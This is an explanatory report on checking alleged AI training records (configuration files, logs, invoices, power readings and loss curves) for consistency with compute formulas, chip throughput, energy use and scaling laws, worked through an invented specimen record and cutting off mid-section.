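# Checking alleged AI training records against physical, economic and scaling-law constraints

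## What an alleged training record contains and what can be checked

An alleged training record is any document that someone presents as a description of a real AI training run, such as a configuration file, a log, a loss curve, a power reading or an invoice. These documents start to matter once a law or treaty limits how much computation a developer may use on a model, because outsiders can rarely observe the computation directly. Suppose an international inspectorate enforces such a limit, and a man who claims to work for a large AI company sends it files that he says come from a secret run above the limit. He may well be an engineer there, but he may also be a prankster, a competitor or someone hoping for a reward, in which case a language model may have written the files.

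The inspectorate can examine the files' metadata and typefaces and trace how the files arrived. It can also run consistency checks, which test whether the numbers in a record agree with one another and with outside facts, such as the speed of a chip or the price of renting one.

### The papers a training run produces

A language model is a large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, software feeds it text cut into tokens, each about the length of a short word or part of one. The model predicts each next token, and the software measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. A large run repeats this step many thousands of times on thousands of linked chips, over weeks or months. Each addition or multiplication is one floating-point operation (FLOP). The total for the run is the training compute, which is the figure that legal thresholds for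 large models mostly use.

The configuration file is a short text file, written before the run starts, that tells the software how many layers the model has and how wide they are, how many tokens to read, which number format to calculate in, and how to divide the work among the chips. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes that developers write a similar file, a machine-readable description of one complete training step, and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it before training begins. No such scheme is in operation, so an inspector has no record fixed before the run to compare with a leaked configuration file.

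During a run, the training software adds a line to the log every few steps with the time, the number of tokens processed so far, the speed and the current prediction error, called the loss. The log also shows crashes and restarts. The loss curve plots the loss against steps or tokens. It normally drops steeply at first and then ever more slowly, regularly enough that researchers have fitted formulas to the pattern. These formulas, called scaling laws, predict the loss from model size, amount of data or compute.

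A power log holds electricity readings, and their usefulness depends on where the meter is. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a few standard meters may cover a whole data centre, but the inspector must then subtract the power used by cooling and other equipment, which adds error. Precise readings for each chip may require changing the server's design.

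An invoice states the price of the run, usually charged by the GPU-hour, which is one AI chip running for one hour. To convert GPU-hours into computation, an inspector needs the chip's peak throughput and the run's utilisation. Peak throughput is the most operations per second the chip can do in a given number format, according to its datasheet. Utilisation (model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU) is the share of that peak that goes to useful model computation.

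### Genuine, true, and a violation

Journalists and lawyers have long distinguished between whether an item is real and whether the information in it is correct. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton report on fact-finding in the age of AI, calls the first question "authentication" and the second "verification". It takes the first term from Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires evidence that "the item is what the proponent claims it is". In the report's example, a photograph of a missile fragment outside a school may be genuine even though the fragment comes from a different missile.

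An authentic training record likewise may not be accurate. A company's real configuration file may describe a run that the company planned but never started, and a real log may contain figures that an engineer inflated to please her managers. A forged record can also contain accurate figures, for example when a source who dares not copy anything at work types true numbers from memory into his own document and passes it off as the original.

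An inspectorate must also decide whether the contents amount to a violation. A genuine and accurate record may describe a run that stayed below the limit or took place before the limit came into force. The decision is partly legal, but under a compute limit it also requires a figure for the compute used, which is only as reliable as the contents it comes from. Consistency checks mainly test whether those contents are accurate. They bear on authenticity only indirectly, since a forger can get the arithmetic right and a genuine document can contain mistakes.

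### Why appearance no longer helps

A detailed technical document used to be some evidence of its own authenticity, because faking one took so much work. An incident in January 2026 showed that it is now much weaker evidence. An anonymous Reddit post accused a food delivery company of giving its drivers a secret "desperation score", and Casey Newton, a technology journalist, wrote to the man who posted it. As Newton recounts in Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, the man sent him a photograph of an employee badge and an 18-page paper full of charts, diagrams and formulas, with a "Confidential" watermark on each page. The paper fooled Newton at first because he lacked the technical knowledge to see that it was nonsense.

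A technical test with Google's Gemini discredited the badge by showing that Google's own AI had generated or edited most or all of the image. Newton took the paper to a former engineer at a ride-sharing company, who found various mistakes in what it described. The engineer explained that companies run experiments and write narrow documents about them, and don't put plans for exploitation and regulatory evasion in writing. This was a check of the paper's contents, although it relied on one man's experience and involved no arithmetic. Platformer also cites the 2017 leak from Emmanuel Macron's campaign, in which Russian military intelligence mixed invented emails with authentic ones to make the invented ones more credible. An inspectorate that authenticates one file in a folder therefore still knows little about whether the others are authentic.

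Experiments support this. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested 136 lay people on real and AI-generated pictures of the kind that parties submit in civil disputes, mostly photographs of damage but also receipts and invoices. Participants were right 64.8% of the time overall, but only 48.5% and 51.0% of the time on images from the two strongest generators, no better than guessing. Four AI models never labelled a real picture as fake, but on average they detected only 5.9% of the images from one of those generators. *Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that software detectors built for photographs lose accuracy on documents. Lead Stories' *Memo About 'Unidentified Humanoid' Is NOT Real Department Of War Document* (2026) says that a fake document with a lot of text offers too little visual information to settle whether AI made it.

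*Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026), however, concludes that image models imitate the surface of identity documents but fail to reproduce their structural and forensic features. This finding offers less reassurance about training records, because a configuration file has no hologram or special paper to reproduce, and a log is plain text that any program can write.

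*GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some forgeries can be detected by checking their arithmetic. The study gave 30 people and five AI models 935 receipts made with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 300 real ones. The people were better than any of the models at seeing visual flaws, but the best models were better at identifying the fakes because they added up the items. Subtotals did not match the lines above them, and the tax did not match the stated rate. The image generator had drawn the digits without calculating anything, so a forger who used a spreadsheet could avoid these errors.

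*Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether professionals could detect forged financial documents. AI agents produced 134 forged files for three fictitious loan applicants by changing the names, addresses and account numbers, but not the amounts, in 47 genuine bank statements, pay slips and tax forms. Three experienced loan reviewers, who did not know about the changes, made 132 judgements. Only 14 of these identified something the forgery had altered, and all 14 concerned mismatched identifiers. Some reviewers complained about cropped-looking transactions and odd backgrounds, but the genuine statements looked the same.

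The breakdown is more useful to an inspectorate than the total. Reviewers noticed clashing identifiers in 9 of 23 cases where the clash was within a single file, and in 5 of 78 where it appeared only between files. Clashes in a folder of training records are mostly between files, such as an invoice and a log or a log and a configuration, so someone has to look for them deliberately. Reviewers found nothing in the 31 files without any contradiction. The study is small, and both it and the receipt study come from a group with ties to Scam.ai, which sells forgery detection.

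These results suggest a distinction between careless and careful forgers. Consistency checks should work well against a careless forger, who makes documents look right without checking the numbers. It is much harder to say how well they work against a careful forger, who knows the checks and makes the numbers agree.

Checks can also hurt honest sources by raising false alarms, which occur when genuine records fail. In an extreme case from the receipt study, xAI's Grok 4 flagged nearly every forged receipt, but also 90.3% of the real ones. The usual measure of how strongly a result supports a record is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is if the record is genuine than if it is forged. For a warning from Grok 4, the ratio is about 0.9, so close to 1 that the warning barely helps an investigator distinguish genuine records from forged ones. Ren and colleagues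 gave their reviewers no unaltered files, so their study provides no false-alarm rate.

### The specimen record

The sample record below illustrates the checks. It is invented and does not describe any real company or training run.

| Document | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Configuration file | A dense model of 500 billion parameters; 15 trillion tokens of text; 16-bit arithmetic |
| Training log | 20,000 H100 chips; a run of 30 days |
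| Loss curve | A smooth fall from beginning to end |
| Invoice | 14.4 million GPU-hours at $2 each, $28.8 million in total |

"Dense" means that the model uses every parameter to process every token. Many recent models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, has roughly a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion for each token, so a sparse model's total parameter count is a poor guide to how much computation it needs. The H100 is a data-centre chip from Nvidia. "16-bit" means that the chips store each number as 16 binary digits during the calculation. The format matters because a chip's peak throughput is different in each one.

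The folder contains no power log and no figure for training compute, so an inspector would have to calculate both the power the run drew from the grid and the compute from other figures. Compute can be calculated either from the size of the model and the amount of training text or from the chips used and the hours they ran.

The man who supplied the folder alleges a breach of a hypothetical treaty that caps training compute at 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations. The scale is realistic. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,384 H100 chips to train Llama 3.1, a dense model with 405 billion parameters.

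### Self-reports and whistleblowers

The 10^25 figure comes from existing law, where it triggers duties but no prohibition. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer whose model reaches that amount of training compute, or expects to, must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The notification includes the developer's own estimate of the compute and the method behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A US executive order used a threshold of 10^26 until it was revoked in 2025. Both regimes relied on developers' self-reports, and in June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues wrote that there was still no technical means to check such claims. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI* accepts self-reporting as a starting point but holds that it cannot replace outside oversight.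 It lists whistleblower protection as one of four routes to verification, along with audits, software and hardware.

Baker and colleagues work this out in the most detail. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle establish compliance without the others:

- security features inside AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use
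- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

The technical layers need years of research and, in some versions, new hardware. Whistleblower programmes could start soon, and large projects have many potential sources. The published contributor lists contain 287 names for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. However, a government or company might confine a secret run to a small, loyal and closely watched group, which automation of research work could shrink further. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more confident and expect such programmes to be effective. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would protect people who report clandestine training runs and provide for challenge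 inspections.

Much less work exists on what an office should do with tips once they arrive. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) say that a programme must both attract and process tips, but they study only how to attract them. Their recommendations make processing harder. They favour rewards, which Baker and colleagues warn may tempt employees to invent allegations, and which they therefore suggest paying only after independent confirmation. Beri and Baker also want sources to be able to stay anonymous. This is sensible, since at least 57% of the whistleblowers in their sample suffered retaliation, but it means the office cannot insist on a name, as Newton did when his source broke off contact. The office must then rely more on the documents.

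*Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), a study of AI-generated visual evidence, recommends checking a doubtful invoice with the firm that issued it or against the ledger. For an alleged training record, that would mean going to the accused company. An inspectorate may not want to alert the company so early, and the company has a strong incentive to call a genuine record fake. Consistency checks don't need anyone's cooperation, so they can come first.

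People checking an alleged training record rely partly on calculation and partly on comparison with the traces that real training runs leave in their logs and plots. They can also draw on evidence from experiments with data invented by language models and from past cases in which outsiders tested technical claims or leaked documents.

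## Whether the chips, the time and the power add up

An investigator can calculate a run's training compute either from the model's size and the amount of training text, or from the number of chips and the hours they ran. Both calculations cover the same additions and multiplications, so for a real run they should give similar totals. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls these the parameter-based and hardware-based approaches.

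### The parameter-based estimate

Most of a language model's parameters are in large grids of numbers called matrices. For each token, the chip multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total. That is two operations, so the forward pass, which computes the model's prediction, takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how a small change in each parameter would have changed the error. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, show why this costs twice as much. Suppose that a layer multiplies a matrix A of parameters by a matrix B of inputs. On the way back, the software has to find out how the error depends on A, because it wants to adjust the parameters. It also has to find out how the error depends on B, because B came out of the layer before and the calculation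 must continue through that layer. Each of these takes another matrix multiplication of the original size. The backward pass therefore costs 4 FLOP per parameter per token, and the total is 6:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × tokens

All parameters are active in a dense model. The token count includes repeats. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes a model trained 164 times on a collection of 61 billion tokens, or about 10 trillion tokens. An inspector who counted the collection only once would underestimate the compute by a factor of 164.

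The formula leaves out some smaller operations, mainly in attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the ones before it. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the formula's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. Both figures are calculated from the model's design, so comparing them doesn't show how well the formula's estimate matches the computation the hardware performed.

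### The hardware-based estimate

The calculation from the chips has four factors:

training compute = chips × peak throughput × seconds × utilisation

The first three give the most computation the chips could have done. According to Erben and colleagues, utilisation is typically between 20% and 60% when developers train language models. One reason it is so low is that a chip calculates much faster than it can fetch numbers from its memory. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that an H100 working in 8-bit numbers can do about 299 multiply-and-add steps in the time it takes to move one byte. To keep the chip busy, the matrices it multiplies must be roughly 900 numbers wide and high, but spreading a run over more chips cuts the matrices into smaller pieces. Chips also spend time waiting for results from other chips.

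Engineers usually calculate utilisation by dividing a parameter-based estimate of the operations the model needed by the number the chips could have done at peak. Nvidia's benchmark instructions for Llama 3.1 405B include this calculation for a single training step, using the step time from the log. An inspector can apply the same formula to any line of an alleged log that gives the step time and the number of tokens per step.

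The two estimates can contradict each other only if the record states its utilisation. Otherwise, they only yield a utilisation figure, and the inspector then checks whether real runs reach it.

The training record for Llama 3.1 405B is a genuine one that passes this test. Meta's model card, reproduced in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, lists 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100 chips. Each chip has a peak throughput of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so at peak those hours would have yielded 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The run needed 3.8 to 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, so its utilisation averaged 35% to 37%, near the middle of the usual range.

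### How close is close enough

Erben and colleagues find that the two approaches give similar results when developers have published all the inputs. They also cite a 2022 comparison by Sevilla and others in which the estimates differed by at most a factor of two, even though some inputs were guesses.

The European Commission's guidelines let developers choose either approach, provided that in their best judgement the estimate is accurate to within 30%. Two honest estimates of the same quantity could therefore differ by a factor of 1.86, if one is 30% too high and the other 30% too low, which is nearly Sevilla's factor of two. The guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), it has had the power to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

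Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator ask for both estimates and treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. They add that this would not uncover deliberate fraud, because the developer supplies the inputs to both estimates. A tenfold tolerance makes sense for a regulator who must avoid accusing honest developers over rough estimates made before training. It is far too loose for alleged internal records, which give exact figures for a run that has supposedly finished.

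### The specimen record

The specimen record's configuration file describes a dense model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Multiplying the product of these numbers by six gives an estimated training compute of 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The log lists 20,000 H100 chips and 30 days, or 2.59 million seconds. At 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second each, the chips could have done at most 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The run would have needed 88% of that, which is physically possible because it is below 100%, but far above the usual maximum of 60%. The specimen run would have done 18% more computation than Llama 3.1 405B on the same type of chip in less than half the GPU-hours.

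At 40% utilisation the same run would have taken 66 days, and even at 60% it would have taken 44. A forger who noticed the problem could fix it by changing one entry, although some changes would conflict with other records in the folder.

| Entry changed | New value | Resulting utilisation | Effect on other figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 66 days | 40% | GPU-hours rise to 31.6 million, but the invoice has 14.4 million |
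| Number of chips | About 44,000 | 40% | The same clash with the invoice |
| Tokens | 6.8 trillion | 40% | Compute falls to 2.05 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Parameters | 228 billion | 40% | Compute falls to 2.05 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Number format | 8-bit | 44% | None |

The last repair, saying that the run used 8-bit arithmetic, is the easiest, and it could also be an innocent explanation. An H100 has twice the peak throughput in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. Nvidia's benchmark for Llama 3.1 405B processed 187,671 tokens per second on 576 H100s, or about 8.6 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip. Nvidia reports 43.6% utilisation, which is consistent only with the 8-bit peak, since the same speed would be 87% of the 16-bit peak. The specimen run requires almost the same speed, 8.7 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip.

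The specimen's speed is implausible in 16-bit arithmetic but ordinary in 8-bit. Training software often mixes formats, and a genuine configuration file might give the format used to store the parameters while the chips multiply in another. Before calling the record a forgery, the inspectorate should ask its source which format the matrix multiplications used, since an engineer who worked on the run should know.

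The contradiction also does little to clear the accused company. The parameter-based estimate is four and a half times the treaty's limit of 10^25 FLOP. The hardware-based estimate is also above the limit across the usual range of utilisation, from 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP at 20% to 3.1 × 10^25 at 60%. If either half of the folder is true, there was probably a violation, but the failed check gives the inspectorate a reason to doubt both halves.

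### Power and energy

Electricity use can also be used to check the hardware. Meta's model card lists the H100's power rating as 700 watts, so 20,000 of them draw 14 megawatts at full power and use about 10.1 gigawatt-hours over 30 days. A building with a 10-megawatt grid connection could not have run them all at full power. An inspector can often find out the connection's size without asking the company.

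The chips draw only part of the power. In its account of the earlier Llama 2, quoted in *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Meta warns that its energy figures leave out the links between chips, the rest of the servers and the cooling. It also notes that a chip's actual draw varies with how hard it works. The extra power differs between sites, so the inspector needs a figure for the building in question. If the other equipment uses half as much power as the chips, the specimen run would have drawn 21 megawatts and used about 15 gigawatt-hours.

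Electricity use also depends on utilisation. A run of 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation needs 31.6 million GPU-hours, and the chips alone would use about 22 gigawatt-hours, more than twice what the specimen's log implies. The chips in Meta's slightly smaller run would have used 21.6 gigawatt-hours at their rated power. An electricity bill could therefore help to distinguish a 30-day run from a 66-day run on the same chips, if the inspector knows the overhead reasonably well and nothing else in the building used much power.

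Erben and colleagues propose a third way to estimate training compute, in which a regulator infers the hours of hardware use from the electricity consumed. The EU's AI Act already requires developers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. A figure from the developer's own documents adds little protection against a forger, who can calculate it as easily as an inspector can. A meter reading from the electricity supplier is better evidence, but it shows only how long and how hard the equipment ran, not whether the chips were training a model, answering customers' questions or doing something else.

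### What loosens the check

The specimen is easy to test because it describes a dense model trained on one type of chip and specifies the number format. Real runs are often messier, and each complication makes an honest record more likely to look odd and a forged one harder to detect.

**Chip variants.** The name "H100" covers several products. *H100*, a reference page from the university computing service Tübingen ML Cloud, lists the SXM version, which plugs into a special server board, and the slower PCIe version, which fits a standard slot. Without sparsity, the SXM version peaks at about 989 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second and the PCIe version at about 756 trillion. On PCIe chips, the specimen run would have needed 115% of peak, which is impossible.

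The datasheet's headline figure for the SXM version is 1,979 trillion operations per second, but according to a footnote this applies only "with sparsity". Nvidia's chips can skip half of the multiplications when half of the parameters in each small group are zero. Ordinary training doesn't use this shortcut, so the inspector should halve the figure. A forger or inspector who missed the footnote would think the run needed a plausible 44% of the chips' peak speed, when it actually needed 88%.

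**Mixture-of-experts models** send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, so only the active parameters belong in the formula. If just 100 billion of the specimen's 500 billion parameters were active, the run would have needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the treaty limit and implies a utilisation of about 18%. A configuration file that doesn't identify the model as a mixture of experts can therefore lead a checker to the wrong conclusion about whether the record is plausible and whether the run was legal.

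**Long texts.** Attention takes more computation as the texts that the model reads at once get longer. The Commission's guidelines treat the simple formula as safe when a model has far more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in such a text. Every large language model passes that test at any length now in use, so the test seems to be a mistake. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's account suggests using the width of a layer instead of the number of parameters, because the computation for attention is proportional to the text length times the width, while the computation for the layer's own matrices is proportional to the width squared. On that account, the formula is safe when the width is far greater than a twelfth of the text length.

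Layers in large models are typically around 10,000 numbers wide. By this rule, attention adds about 7% to the compute for texts of 8,000 tokens and more than doubles it at 131,000. This is consistent with Nvidia's benchmark, where the operation count for a text of 8,192 tokens is about 9% above the simple formula.

**Recomputation.** To save memory, some runs discard intermediate results during the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. If a run repeats the whole forward pass, its chips perform 8 FLOP per parameter per token, but the usual definition of utilisation counts only 6. The Commission does not require developers to count the repeated work. An inspector should look for this setting in the configuration file, because it lowers the highest utilisation the run can reach. With full recomputation, the specimen's 88% would mean the chips worked at 117% of their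 peak.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Generating each token takes only a forward pass, at 2 FLOP per parameter, but the model may generate far more tokens than it learns from. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate private training data, including data the developer discards, and gives the example of a developer who generates 100 samples and keeps 10. If the samples are equally long and the same model writes them, each token used for training takes 6 FLOP per parameter for training and 20 for generating ten tokens, for a total of 26, more than four times what the simple formula gives.

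GPU-hours on an invoice may cover several runs, failed experiments or work for customers. Erben and colleagues point out that engineers can't measure utilisation separately for two programs that share a chip. If the programs use different number formats, the researchers recommend assuming the peak throughput of the smallest format, which may overstate the compute. If the number or type of chips changed during a run, the inspector should calculate the compute for each period and add up the results, following the method in the Commission's guidelines.

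Most of these complications lower the implied utilisation, because idle time, recomputation, discarded samples and other people's jobs all take up chip time that the formula does not count. A low figure is therefore weak evidence of forgery, while a high one is much harder to explain, since the only common innocent causes are a smaller number format, a faster chip or inactive parameters. This makes it safer for a forger to list too many chips or too many days, although he then has to account for a larger bill.

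### Newer chips

Developers in 2026 also use chips much faster than the H100, and the number format matters more on the newest ones. The table gives peak throughput without sparsity, in units of 10^15 FLOP per second.

| Nvidia chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (PCIe) | 0.76 | 1.5 | None listed |
| H100 (SXM) | 0.99 | 2.0 | None listed |
| Blackwell (B200) | About 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
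| Rubin | 4 | 17.5 | 35 |

The 8-bit and 4-bit figures for Blackwell and Rubin come from *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, a page by the chip rental company CUDO Compute. The 16-bit figure for Rubin comes from the hardware news site Wccftech. The chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis puts Rubin's 16-bit throughput at about 1.6 times that of the GB200, a Blackwell product, which implies a figure of roughly 2.5 for Blackwell.

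An inspector who doesn't know whether a run used 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic is uncertain about an H100's peak throughput by a factor of two. For a Rubin chip the factor is more than four, or almost nine if 4-bit arithmetic is also possible. This uncertainty is wider than the whole range of normal utilisation, so a record that lists a Rubin chip but no number format is very unlikely to fail this check. The Commission's guidelines count operations in every format equally, so a developer who moves to smaller formats reaches a legal threshold with fewer chips.

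With 20,000 Rubin chips at 40% utilisation, the specimen run would take 16 days in 16-bit arithmetic and less than 4 in 8-bit. The forger could therefore make the run physically possible by naming a newer chip, but he would then have to explain plausibly when the company got so many of them and what it paid.

Inspectors also have to use the power rating for the exact chip product. The Llama 2 paper lists two ratings, 350 and 400 watts, for the A100, the H100's predecessor. An inspector who applied the H100's 700 watts to every chip would produce false alarms.

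### Limits that money does not remove

A forger might claim an enormous run and list enough chips to supply the computation. Beyond some size this fails, because the chips have to exchange results and the training steps have to happen in sequence. Adding chips leaves each with less work and increases the data they have to move, so utilisation falls. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated in 2024 that, with the hardware and methods of the time, utilisation in a three-month run would start to drop beyond about 10^28 FLOP, and that a run beyond about 10^31 FLOP would be infeasible at any price.

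*Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a plainer account from Epoch AI, where Erdil worked, explains the upper limit by latency, the delay in communication between chips. Each training step passes forwards and backwards through every layer, with about two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction, and the chips must exchange results after each multiplication. If an exchange takes at least 9 microseconds and the model has 120 layers, a step takes at least 4 × 120 × 9 microseconds, or about 4.3 milliseconds. Larger models need more steps, so with a fixed deadline each step must be shorter, until the required time per step falls below this minimum.

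The specimen run is far from this limit. At 4 million tokens per step, 15 trillion tokens would take 3.75 million steps. A 30-day run would allow 0.69 seconds per step, about 160 times the minimum.

The limits depend strongly on how long the run lasts. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas, the largest feasible run grows with the square of its duration, so a one-month run, a third as long as the one they assume, hits the first limit at about 10^27 FLOP instead of 10^28. A record of 10^28 FLOP in 30 days at normal utilisation would be suspicious however many chips the invoice listed. A forger could raise the limit by claiming a longer run, but too long a run would also be implausible. Erben and colleagues put the usual duration at two to four months, and Epoch AI finds that training for more than about nine months makes little economic sense because hardware and methods improve in the meantime.

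These estimates come from a model of training, and later work has already changed them. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that developers could increase the number of tokens per step only slowly as models grew. A study by Zhang and others, published within days of theirs, found that the number can grow faster, and Epoch AI calculated that this would raise the first limit to around 3 × 10^30 FLOP. The balance between memory speed and arithmetic speed has changed less than the headline speeds of newer chips suggest. Rubin's memory is between six and seven times as fast as the H100's, and its 8-bit arithmetic is nearly nine times as fast. At 8-bit precision, Rubin therefore has to do about 400 multiply-and-add steps per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy, compared with about 300 on an H100, although the balance has improved for 16-bit arithmetic.

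For now, the limits would catch only forgeries that greatly exaggerate the compute used. Epoch AI estimated that the largest known training run in 2024 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP and that training compute was growing four to five times a year. If that pace continued, the largest runs at the end of 2026 would use about 10^27 FLOP, still a tenth of the original limit for a three-month run.

### How many numbers a forger can choose

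The strength of all these checks depends on how many figures a forger can set as he likes before the others follow. The physical side of a record involves ten quantities: active parameters, tokens, training compute, number of chips, peak throughput, duration, utilisation, GPU-hours, power and energy. If the chip's power rating and the building's overhead are known, five equations connect them:

- compute = 6 × active parameters × tokens
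- compute = chips × peak throughput × seconds × utilisation
- GPU-hours = chips × hours
- power = chips × rated power × overhead
- energy = power × hours

With ten quantities and five equations, the forger can choose five numbers. He can pick the number of parameters, tokens and chips more or less freely, but peak throughput has to come from a short list of chips and formats, and utilisation should lie between 20% and 60%. Once he has fixed the other four numbers, that utilisation range lets the duration vary only threefold.

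The specimen's forger correctly calculated that 20,000 chips running for 720 hours make 14.4 million GPU-hours. But he made the mistake of choosing the duration as well as the model, the text and the chips, and didn't notice that together these choices fixed the utilisation at 88%.

A detailed log adds the number of tokens per step, the number of steps, the seconds per step and the tokens per second. Three more equations link these four figures to the others, so the forger has four more figures to fill in but only one more free choice. The extra detail is a risk for a careless forger, but a careful one can put all eight equations into a spreadsheet, enter six numbers and copy out the rest.

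A forger loses some of his freedom to choose the figures when one comes from an outside source. If the electricity supplier's meter fixes the energy, the product of chips and hours must match it. If a satellite image or a customs record also fixes the number of chips, the duration follows, and the forger can no longer choose the model, the text and the number format independently. He would have to know the outside figures before he started writing the records.

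## Whether the losses fit known scaling behaviour

The equations that link chips, time, power and training text don't include the loss, so a forger who has made those figures agree must still invent a loss curve and its final value. Scaling laws predict the final loss, and other formulas predict the curve's shape from settings in the configuration file.

At each position in the text, the training software calculates the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of these values. A loss of 1.89, for example, means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 15%, because e^−1.89 is about 0.15.

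### The scaling-law formula

In 2022 a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. One formula described their final losses well:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the final loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of real runs. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, and it is above zero because most sentences can continue in more than one way. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from the limited amount of text. Researchers call the sum of these two terms the reducible loss. With α and β around a third, doubling N or D shrinks the corresponding term by about a fifth.

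The formula's constants are less certain than they appear. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to 240 of the DeepMind results, which they read off a published chart. Their constants match those results better than the original ones, which came from fitting software that had stopped too early. The table applies both sets of constants to the specimen record's 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens.

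| Constants | E | Model-size term | Text term | Predicted final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann's team | 1.693 | 406.4/N^0.3392 = 0.044 | 410.7/D^0.2849 = 0.072 | 1.81 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482.01/N^0.3478 = 0.041 | 2085.43/D^0.3658 = 0.032 | 1.89 |

The two predictions are based on the same experiments but differ by 0.08, which is more than the specimen's entire reducible loss under the second set of constants.

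It is also larger than the difference in loss between a legal and an illegal run. A model with 111 billion parameters trained on the same 15 trillion tokens would use almost exactly 10^25 FLOP, the limit in the hypothetical treaty. Besiroglu and colleagues' constants give it a final loss of 1.92, which is 0.03 higher than the specimen's, and their standard error for E alone is also 0.03.

### What else sets the final loss

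The constants also apply only to the text and tokens that the DeepMind team used. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, documents a genuine run that a test based on them would wrongly identify as a forgery. The institute's largest model has about 375 billion parameters, uses about 23 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in its main phase, almost the same number as the specimen. Its loss averaged 0.98 over the last 1,000 steps, but the formula cannot give a value below E, which is 1.69 or 1.82.

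The training text probably explains most of the gap. About 10 trillion of the institute's training tokens were synthetic, including worked solutions to mathematics and coding problems, which are easier to predict than ordinary web pages. The same run also shows that a genuine loss curve can rise when the text changes, so a checker who expected a steady fall would have raised a false alarm. Near the end of the first half, the loss averaged 0.88. The team then switched to a different mix of data and restarted the optimiser, the program that adjusts the parameters, and the loss averaged 1.10 over the next 100 steps. It never got back to 0.88 in that phase, even after another 8 trillion tokens, but it fell to 0.41 during later training on more carefully chosen material.

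How text is split into tokens also matters, because the loss is an average per token. The smallest K2-Horizon model has a vocabulary (the list of tokens it can read and produce) of 64,256 tokens, and the others have 250,624. The smaller vocabulary splits the same text into more tokens, and the team lengthened one training stage's texts from 32,000 to 40,000 tokens to allow for this. If a text becomes 25% more tokens and a model predicts the whole text equally well, its loss per token is 20% lower. A loss of 1.89 would become 1.51 without any change in the model's ability.

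The vocabulary size does allow a simple check on the loss at the start of training. An untrained model spreads its probability roughly evenly over the vocabulary, so its loss should start near the natural logarithm of the vocabulary's size, which is 11.1 and 12.4 for the two K2-Horizon vocabularies. A log that shows a loss of 6 at the first step contradicts a configuration file that lists either vocabulary, unless the run continued from an earlier model. The scaling law can't predict this starting loss because its text term grows without limit as the number of tokens approaches zero.

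### How far the formula can be extended

Hoffmann's team trained models with up to about 16 billion parameters on up to 500 billion tokens. The specimen is about 30 times larger in both respects, so it used at least 900 times as much compute as any of those runs.

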